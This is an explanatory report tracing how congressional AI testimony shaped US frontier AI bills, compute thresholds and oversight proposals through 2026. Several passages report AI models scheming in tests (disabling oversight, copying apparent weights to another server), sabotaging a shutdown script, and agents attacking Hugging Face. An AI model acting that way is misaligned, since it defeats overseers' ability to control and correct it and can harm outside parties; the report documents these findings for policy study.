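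The 2023 witnesses had raised nearly all of these dangers. Altman gave Kennedy the example of testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," as SecurityWeek quoted him, meaning copy itself onto computers its developer did not control. At the July hearing, before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal described the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. The 2025 bill would require the Secretary's plan to analyze "self-replication capabilities."

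Blumenthal chaired both hearings, so he may well have taken this concern from Altman, but the senators could also have learned of it from Amodei or from a published test. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and OpenAI published the results two months before Altman testified. Amodei later cited the group when he wrote about testing whether autonomous systems could escape control.

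Bengio had warned about systems that develop their own goals, and Russell described his research topic as how to keep power, "forever," over entities that become more powerful than people. The bill lists unintended goals and resistance to shutdown among its loss-of-control scenarios, but it does not adopt either witness's remedy. Bengio wanted to ban some highly advanced systems until there was clear evidence of safety, and Russell wanted a compulsory shutdown mechanism. The bill would count a model disabling its off switch as an incident, but it would not require companies to build one.

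One clause has a more specific counterpart in the July hearing, where Blumenthal asked Amodei whether the law should set qualifications for testers. The bill would do so by requiring red teams as skilled as serious attackers. The link is still only a shared theme, and Blumenthal raised the idea before Amodei agreed with it.

#### What researchers had found since

By September 2025, researchers had observed in experiments some of what the witnesses had predicted. In December 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave six models goals and put them in simulated situations where deception would help. For example, a model might find a note saying that its developers planned to replace it. Five of the six schemed in at least one test. Some tried to disable oversight or to copy files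 presented as their own weights to another server.

The experiments showed that models could scheme when researchers gave them a reason to, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The paper's summary describes scheming as AI agents covertly pursuing misaligned goals, "hiding their true capabilities and objectives." The bill defines the same word using the same phrase, with "its" in place of "their." The match is short but distinctive, and closer than any between the bill's definitions and the 2023 testimony. The phrase could have reached the drafters through a briefing or a news story rather than the paper itself.

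Other research could have inspired the references to shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that an OpenAI model had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The hearings probably made Hawley and Blumenthal receptive to such findings, but the research is the more likely source of the bill's technical vocabulary.

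### Wording shared with the 2024 Romney bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act most closely matches the wording of another bill. Both define "deploy" in the same words, except for their names for the technology and developer and a hyphen in "open-source." Both also define a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run," an odd way to say "starting to train."

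| Subject | 2024 Romney bill | 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | To "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model "outside the custody of the developer" | The same words, applied to a "system" |
| Developer | Includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" | The same phrase |
| Systems covered | Over 10^26 operations, with conditions on purpose and availability | Over 10^26 operations, for any purpose |
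| Changing the definition | Commerce recommends changes to Congress | Energy proposes a rule, which needs a joint resolution |
| Who tests | The developer, using a government test | The Energy Department, with outsiders where feasible |
| Power to block a release | Yes, for weapons and cyber risks | None based on test results |
| Daily fine | At most $1,000,000 | At least $1,000,000 |
| Funding | Authorizes $50 million | Provides none |
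| Expiry | None | After seven years |

Two drafters working separately would be very unlikely to produce both passages. The Romney bill came first, reaching the U.S. Senate nine months earlier. Most links between witnesses and bills are much weaker, because many people were proposing tests, licenses and audits at the same time in ordinary language.

The match does not show that Hawley or Blumenthal consulted Romney's group. Both had the chance, since they had served with Romney and Hassan on the Homeland Security committee. But lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel draft bills for senators of both parties, and one of them may have reused a definition.

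The shared wording also makes one apparent link to testimony look weaker. The 2025 bill's phrase about training runs could have come from the Romney bill rather than from Alstott and Smith, who had both wanted oversight to begin before or during training. The 2025 bill does not include the Romney bill's only explicit citation of testimony, a finding about the September 2023 hearing.

### Licensing becomes a recommendation

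Licensing was the first of five pillars in the 2023 framework, but it appears only once in the bill, in the list of what the Secretary's plan must cover. The plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, "licensing requirements" and oversight structures, all based on test results. Read strictly, this requires the Secretary to recommend some form of licensing, but Congress would have to pass another law before any company needed a license.

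The bill would have the Secretary use the same plan to suggest any changes needed for permanent oversight, such as more money, a separate agency or an office added to an existing one. Montgomery and Russell had disagreed in 2023 about whether to create a new agency. Blumenthal sided with Russell then, but two years later he was willing to ask the Energy Department for its recommendation. The plan would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, which Alstott and Matheny had recommended in some form and the Romney bill had partly required.

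The bill leaves out much of the rest of the framework. It has no right to sue for people harmed by AI, no export controls, no rules about telling users they are dealing with AI, and no public database of incidents. Some of this moved into separate bills. Hawley proposed a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in the same week, and he and Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act to protect children from chatbots. The bill does keep the framework's concern for workers, which came from the sponsors themselves. The framework would have required reports on jobs, and the new bill counts damage to labor markets as part of an adverse incident.

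The bill's provision on nationalization is new. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Officials would have to work out what a seizure or some alternative might involve, to give Congress a plan to consider, but the clause would not let the department seize a company.

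None of the main proposals from the 2023 Judiciary witnesses went this far. Bengio came closest when he proposed restricting the most capable models to license holders, many of whom would be required to serve the public good. Stevens asked for a government AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but alongside private work. A more likely source is the debate that followed *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would end up running the development of superintelligence. Biometric Update called this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause and reported that the sponsors saw planning for extreme scenarios as an advantage.

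### Arguments about the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that companies should not be the only ones to judge their own products. Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Toner and Saunders had given the two senators firsthand accounts of commercial pressure on safety work, so sworn testimony supports this reason for the bill. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie emphasized the testing for weaponization and loss of control and the data it would produce for later regulation.

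Both sponsors also said the bill would inform the public, but the text does not require the department to publish anything. Companies would get reports on their own models, Congress would get the plan, and some of the testing would be classified. A member of Congress could publicize unclassified parts of the plan, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular chatbot might learn nothing from the program.

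Coyle worried instead that too much could get out. He pointed out that the bill does not limit how the department shares companies' information, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a competitor could not simply request a rival's weights. Theft is a more serious danger, because the department might end up holding weights from every leading American developer, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. The Romney bill would have required developers to meet cybersecurity standards and the government to protect what they submitted, but the new bill includes neither requirement.

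The Energy Department has experience with this kind of secret because it looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and it also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Alstott and the Romney group had both named it as a possible home for AI oversight. It is a less obvious choice for judging whether AI is eroding civil liberties or healthy labor markets. A red team can test whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, but no test of a single model before release can show how many people will lose their jobs.

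Coyle also noted that the bill provides no new money. Expert red teams are expensive, and the department would have to pay them from its existing budget. If the department could afford only superficial tests, companies could advertise their participation without having learned much about their models.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, has argued that testing before release is important but "not enough," because it cannot find every risk. He wanted lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events, so that the government could learn from what happened after release. Amodei had expected that some model would eventually pass its tests and turn out to be unsafe. The bill defines adverse AI incidents at length but doesn't require companies to report them. The department could request such information under its general power to request materials, but it would have to know what to ask for.

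Amodei's priorities had shifted somewhat by 2025. Biometric Update reported that he was urging Congress to make developers disclose how they tested powerful models and publish plans for reducing risks, but that his remarks did not endorse this bill. These measures would give the public more information than the bill does, and they are less demanding for companies than the requirement he recommended in 2023 that models pass tests.

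### The letter of September 2026

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, opposed heavy regulation. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after that referral.

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as arguing that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They added that industry-led evaluations were not enough. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced their fears in the week before Solender's report.

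The quoted passages rely on these incidents and do not mention the hearings. The incidents were better evidence than testimony that AI systems could act outside their operators' control, but they were weaker evidence for this bill. Under the bill, the Energy Department could have tested OpenAI's models before the attack, since participation does not depend on a model's release, and it might have noticed the problem. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to isolate its experiments properly or fix anything the department found.

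The letter did not produce a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut." Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators of both parties agreed. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

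Hawley had also become chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee, and on 30 September he held a hearing there on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said it had received only the Friday before. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, testified a year after the bill used a phrase from his organization's paper. He recommended compulsory evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill, while Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design.

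By early December 2026, attention had moved to stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) names three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) is not among them. It has not become law and will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though both sponsors will still be in the Senate and could reintroduce it.

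## Which numbers reached bill text, and where did they come from?

The 2024 Romney bill and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill both cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A witness suggested that figure to senators in September 2023, about six weeks before President Biden put it in his executive order on AI. Witnesses also gave senators dates by which AI might become dangerous and rates at which it was improving, but neither bill contains any of those numbers.

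### Dates for dangerous and human-level AI

In July 2023 Amodei wrote that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, they would be able to fill in all the missing steps in two to three years. Near the end of the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim for, with "some chance of 2024", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

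Bengio had once thought human-level AI would take between a few decades and a century. By July 2023 his estimate was "a few years to a couple of decades". He worried most that it might arrive in about five years, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare.

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, mostly reported other people's estimates, including Geoffrey Hinton's of 5 to 20 years. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough, and thought the field still needed several conceptual breakthroughs whose timing was hard to predict. He wanted to prepare anyway, and gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

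The insiders who testified in September 2024 gave some shorter timelines. Toner said many people inside the leading companies thought they might build human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. Saunders considered three years plausible.

| Witness | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI could fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon in 2 to 3 years | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
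| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades | Mid-2020s to early 2040s, with 2028 as the worrying case |
| Russell, quoting Hinton, July 2023 | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Toner, on company insiders, September 2024 | Human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, or 1 to 3 in some people's view | 2034 to 2044, or 2025 to 2027 |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Human-level AI plausible within 3 years | By 2027 |

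Before anyone drafted a bill, Blumenthal had twice restated these forecasts using only the short end of their range. He opened the July hearing by saying that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away, but only Amodei had given a timeframe, and his was two to three years. Later Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away." Bengio replied that it could also be a couple of decades.

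The bills give no dates for future AI capabilities. The fourth finding in the U.S. Senate's text of the Romney bill is that terrorists or hostile governments "could one day" use advanced models to cause widespread harm. Alstott made a stronger claim at the hearing cited in the next finding, telling senators that existing models could already assist with biological attacks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's sense of Congress describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" without specifying how fast. It also calls for options in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

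The senators had good reasons to leave dates out. No single year could fairly represent Bengio's range, and a forecast that proved wrong while the bill was in committee would have helped the bill's opponents. RAND's experiment had also found no measurable effect on biological attacks from the models of 2023, which made Alstott's present-tense claim harder to defend.

But the dates were a large part of the case for acting quickly. Amodei had urged Congress to write policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years, because it might be radically different from that of 2023. The phrase "could one day" fits a danger in 2060 as well as one in 2026. If Congress had passed the Romney bill in January 2025, the new office could have taken until January 2026 to issue its standards, halfway through the period Amodei had warned about. His forecast was a fairly good guide to when companies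 would have to take the risk seriously, since Anthropic tightened its safeguards because of that risk in May 2025.

### Amodei's growth rates

Amodei based his forecast on a formula. He told senators they could roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He then gave a growth rate for each. Blumenthal listed the same three factors in his opening remarks but left out the rates.

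| Yearly growth | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips per model | 2 times | 5 times |
| Chip speed | 1.4 times (doubling every two years) | 2 times (doubling every year) |
| Raw compute (the two rows above multiplied) | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| Algorithms | 2 times | 2 times |
| All three together | 5.7 times | 20 times |

The raw compute row assumes that companies train each new model for about as long as the last. In his testimony, Russell cited a figure from the investor Ian Hogarth that computing budgets for the largest projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012. That averages about 5.3-fold growth a year over 11 years, which is consistent with the row.

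A threshold of 10^26 operations measures only raw compute, so it doesn't account for improvements in algorithms that let a company get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous ability took just over 10^26 operations to produce in 2023. If algorithms improved at Amodei's rate, it would take about 5 × 10^25 in 2024, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2025 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The bills would cover only the 2023 model, though all four would be equally dangerous.

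MIRI estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a faster rate than Amodei's. At that rate, the 2026 model would need only about 4 × 10^24 operations.

Neither bill contains any of Amodei's rates. The closest passage is in the Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would have the Energy Secretary propose rules that "account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". Amodei had used the phrase "algorithmic efficiency", but it is common in writing about AI, so the match is only thematic.

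### Who proposed 10^26 first?

None of the three witnesses in July 2023 proposed a number for a compute threshold. The numbers came from RAND.

On 19 April 2023, a month before Altman's first hearing, Matheny told an Armed Services subcommittee that the Defense Department should require companies to report large AI projects. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. His examples of what to cover were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

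Matheny did not define a bit operation. US export rules rate chips by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each value the chip works on. If he counted in a similar way, his threshold would equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers. Both are close to the figure that later appeared in the bills.

Alstott proposed that figure to Hassan and Romney's subcommittee five months later. He said the rules against theft could apply to frontier models trained with ">10^26 operations", which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He testified 41 days before Biden signed the executive order. No earlier witness at the main AI hearings appears to have proposed the same number.

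Alstott probably did not invent the 10^26 figure, though. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already used it as an example of a possible threshold. Bengio's written testimony linked to that paper.

RAND may also have influenced the order directly. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND played a key role in drafting the order, and links RAND to its reporting requirements. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House before joining RAND.

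In September 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny asking, among other things, for a detailed account of RAND's role in the order. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his questions. Cruz opposed the order, and his questions are not evidence of what RAND did.

If RAND helped write the reporting rules, Alstott's testimony may have made public a number that officials were already considering, or officials may have taken the number from RAND. Either way, the testimony itself may have had little effect on the order. Good evidence connects RAND to the order, but it does not establish who chose 10^26.

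### What the bills copied from the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested, to make companies report on their largest models and computing clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month after Romney's group introduced its bill and eight months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs.

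The order's threshold was "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, which could be "integer or floating-point" (calculations with whole numbers or with decimals). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses exactly the same words. The Romney bill has the same number but refers to "a total quantity of compute power" and leaves out the kinds of operation. So the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold probably didn't come from the Romney bill, although the two bills share several odd definitions. It could have come from the order or from SB 53, a California bill with the same threshold in nearly the same words, which the state's governor signed on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill.

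The Romney bill's definition of a large data center is closer to the order's. Both texts describe machines that are "physically co-located" and have "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of" 10^20 operations per second, and both mention network connections of over 100 gigabits per second. Both also mistakenly leave out "at least" before the capacity, so read literally they would cover only a data center with a capacity of exactly 10^20. A court would surely treat the number as a minimum, but two drafters working separately would be unlikely to make the same omission in the same phrase.

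Other definitions came from the order. The order defined red-teaming partly as a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks from misuse. The Romney bill has almost the same list but omits "or discriminatory", which fits its sponsors' decision to leave out bias. The order applied to models that exhibit certain dangerous abilities "or could be easily modified to exhibit" them, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses nearly the same words to define superintelligence.

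| Subject | Executive order | 2024 Romney bill | 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Biology models | More than 10^23, if trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Data centers | 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second | No figure |
| Who can change the model threshold | Commerce Department | Congress, after advice from Commerce | Congress, by approving a rule from the Energy Department |

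These textual matches link the bills to the order, and they are much stronger than any between the bills and the 2023 testimony on forecasts. Their only connection to testimony is through RAND, whose two witnesses had publicly proposed the order's legal basis and its main number.

### The lower threshold for biology

The White House order had a second threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA or proteins. These models are much smaller than chatbots but may be more useful to someone designing a virus. Neither bill includes this threshold.

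The omission is especially strange in the Romney bill, whose sponsors were worried about biological weapons. The Senate text mentions models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but such a model must also be trained with more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the order's threshold for biology models. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein design model released in 2024, with about 10^24 operations, which is ten times the order's threshold but a hundredth of the bill's. The bill's provision on specialized biology models might not have covered any existing model.

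The senators' April 2024 framework already had this gap, which they did not explain. They may have wanted to spare university laboratories, which can afford to train a model of 10^23 operations but not one of 10^26. Or they may have been thinking mainly of chatbots that coach amateurs, the danger Amodei and Alstott had described. Neither bill included Alstott's own number for biology, a length of 50 base pairs above which synthetic genetic material would be screened.

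### What a 10^20 data center can do

A data center with the capacity named in the Romney bill, 10^20 operations per second, could train a model at the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations within weeks. At full theoretical speed, the run would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take 29 days.

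Alstott's threshold for computing clusters was more than 10,000 chips. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform just under 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a data center would need about 100,000 of them to reach the bill's threshold of 10^20. The bill's threshold was therefore about ten times Alstott's and a hundred times Matheny's.

A developer with 10,000 H100s could still pass 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, or in about nine and a half months at 40% of that speed. The bill would cover the model, but the owner of the data center would not have to report the site. This would weaken the reporting rule as an early warning, because officials could not use it to find every site capable of training a covered model.

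The bill also does not specify how precise the operations must be. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in Memphis with 100,000 H100s. Its capacity was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second when counted in 16-bit operations, just under the threshold, but nearly double the threshold when counted in 8-bit operations, which the same chips perform twice as fast. If Matheny's unit worked like the one in the export rules, it would have avoided this problem by accounting for the bit length of the operations.

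### Changing the thresholds

The figures in the White House order applied only until the Commerce Department set its own, which it was supposed to update regularly. The department would not have needed Congress's approval to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, or to raise it to exempt models that had turned out to be harmless.

Both bills take that power away from officials. Under the Romney bill, the Commerce Secretary would make regular recommendations based on what models could do to create CBRN and cyber risks, but these would change nothing unless Congress passed a law. The subparagraph about these recommendations is headed "Alternate definition", although it does not contain one. The bill does not provide for a similar review of its definition of a data center.

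The Senate's text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary write a replacement definition at any time. The definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. In practice this is about as hard as passing a law, since both chambers must pass the resolution and the president must normally sign it. But Congress would have a finished text to vote on, and the Secretary could propose something other than a compute threshold, perhaps one based on capabilities, as Altman had preferred in 2023. The bill does not require the Secretary to propose anything.

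Keeping the decision in Congress prevents a single official from bringing a whole new group of companies under the law, but it also delays any change. The Commerce Secretary's first recommendations would be due after two years. By then, at Amodei's rate of improvement, a model could match an earlier one's abilities with a quarter of the operations. Congress might then take years to act on the recommendations.

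### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

The main advantage of compute over capability is that a company can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can also roughly check the company's figure from the number of chips and the length of the run, as in the calculations above. Alstott wanted oversight to start with hardware because training a powerful model takes thousands of advanced chips in one place, and those chips are easier to find than software. Russell pointed out that very few companies can make such chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

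A high threshold also spares small companies. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of full speed, which would cost about $140 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Few startups could spend that much on one model. This partly answers the worry that regulation would protect OpenAI and Microsoft from new competitors.

Supporters' case also doesn't depend on compute being an accurate measure of danger. Under both bills, the threshold only decides which models to examine, and the tests are supposed to find out which of those are dangerous. A rough filter is acceptable if it catches most of the models that need testing and few that don't.

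The threshold may stop capturing the most capable models. A week after Romney's group introduced its bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to download and reported results comparable to those of leading American models. Based on the size of the model and its training data, training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, around a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. The bill would not have covered V3, even though the bill's sponsors wanted to keep dangerous models out of the hands of America's adversaries and had written special rules for open release.

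In 2023, Bengio listed four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, whether its goals match its operators' intentions, its intellectual power, and what it can affect in the world. Compute contributes only to intellectual power, along with algorithms and data. An AI system that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating, he wrote, and the number of operations used in training does not measure that difference.

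Since late 2024, companies have also improved their models by having them do more computation while answering each question. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. The extra computation can make a model much better at difficult problems without adding to its training compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run a model, but its threshold counts only the power used in training, so the broader definition probably makes no difference.

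A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. When Alstott proposed 10^26, he said no existing model had come near it. In April 2024 the Romney group still said the models it wanted to cover had yet to be developed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had passed the threshold. Any 2026 count of such models relies partly on estimates like this, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more passing it each year than the year before.

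Many of those models will be well behind the best of their time. The government would have to assign some of its limited testing staff to them, while efficient models below the threshold would not be covered. Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models would meet that definition each year through 2028, which would give a testing office a much steadier workload.

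Ossoff had asked the September 2023 witnesses to choose between these approaches, and both groups of senators later chose the fixed number. A moving threshold would release a model from oversight once rivals had trained much larger ones, even if the older model could still help someone make a weapon. It would also miss a small biology model or an efficient one like DeepSeek-V3. Covering those would take a second test based on what a model can do, or a lower threshold for particular kinds of training data, as the executive order had for biology.

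## Which proposals from 2023 and 2024 return in the bills of 2026?

Nearly every main proposal from the hearings came back in the bills of 2026, including tests before release, outside audits, a power to block dangerous models and a way to shut them down. Members of Congress also proposed halting the most advanced AI development, which few witnesses had supported. None of these proposals has become law.

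The sponsors could cite events more recent than the hearings. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in September current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic made their fears public. Comparing the dates of these events with the date of a bill's text shows which of them could have influenced it.

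| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require safety plans and audits; allow emergency orders against dangerous models | Introduced 23 July; sent to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Require a way to shut models down; let Homeland Security order its use | Introduced in the House 23 July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and create an agency | Announced 3 September as forthcoming, before the sponsors had released the full text |
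| Senate draft (John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Create a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Hawley's liability plan | Make companies liable for recklessly designed AI | Announced 29 September as a forthcoming bill |
| Framework by Maria Cantwell | Six principles, including mandatory standards and testing | Published 7 October; no legal text |

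### Tests before release

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, to publish and follow a safety plan. Each company would set risk thresholds in its plan, assess each frontier model against them and decide whether to release it. The company would publish the results by the time it releases the model. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans, but models would not have to pass a government test, and the bill is much weaker than Amodei's 2023 proposal.

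The FRONTIER Act's definitions come largely from SB 53, the California law of 2025. Both texts define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both also list crimes an unsupervised model might commit, including theft "by false pretense." The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53 among the "closely related" state laws that the bill would override. Testimony may have influenced California's legislators, but showing that would take evidence from California.

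Like the two earlier bills, the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing used to improve a model after its original training also counts toward this threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is strange because the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

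Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the government to do more of the testing. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) lists mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers among her aims. At a hearing on telecommunications, Cantwell had said that the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security must lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

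The link between Cantwell and Stevens is only thematic. Stevens recommended the national laboratories to the Energy Committee in 2023, and Cantwell sat on that committee, but she also represents a state with a national laboratory and has sponsored a bill on federal AI testing since April 2024. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a later version of that bill, which would write the Commerce Department's AI testing center into law. The incidents of 2026 may explain why Cantwell published a framework in October, but she had wanted federal testing for much longer.

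### A power to block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

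As in the 2024 Romney bill, a developer could release a model unless an official intervened. But the new power also covers models that evade their developers' control and models that a company never releases. An order could limit a model to certain users or require particular safeguards, which restores some of the flexibility of the license tiers that Romney's group dropped.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that any model posing such a risk today qualifies, even if a disaster this year is very unlikely. A company would surely reply that Congress must have included the word "imminent" for a reason.

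The Commerce Department's June order probably explains this part of the bill better than any testimony does. The department issued it under its export powers after concluding that safeguards on Anthropic's models could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export rules for this purpose again. The July attack is a less likely source, because the bill's printed text dates from the day after OpenAI's disclosure and already contains a detailed procedure for orders and appeals.

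Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and Klobuchar that would give the government a different power. Their draft would let it stop the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

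Like the Romney bill, this draft addresses weapons. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Alstott had told senators in 2023 that nobody in government had clear authority to stop a deadly deployment, and Klobuchar had taken part in the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings. But the draft has not been published, so nobody can check it for a witness's wording. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. The employees' warnings came at about the same time, so they may explain the bill's momentum, though not necessarily its contents.

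### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act would require two levels of outside checking. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety plans. The largest, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization." This verifier would judge whether the developer's plan was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months and tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent danger within 72 hours.

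The FRONTIER Act includes versions of two of Toner's requests that the Romney bill left out, licensed auditors and disclosure of internal uses. Every three months, large developers would send the government summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, though SB 53 already requires those summaries on the same schedule. The Act's licensed verifiers match Toner's request more closely, though only in theme.

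The July attack cannot have inspired the licensed verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that they were already in the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June.

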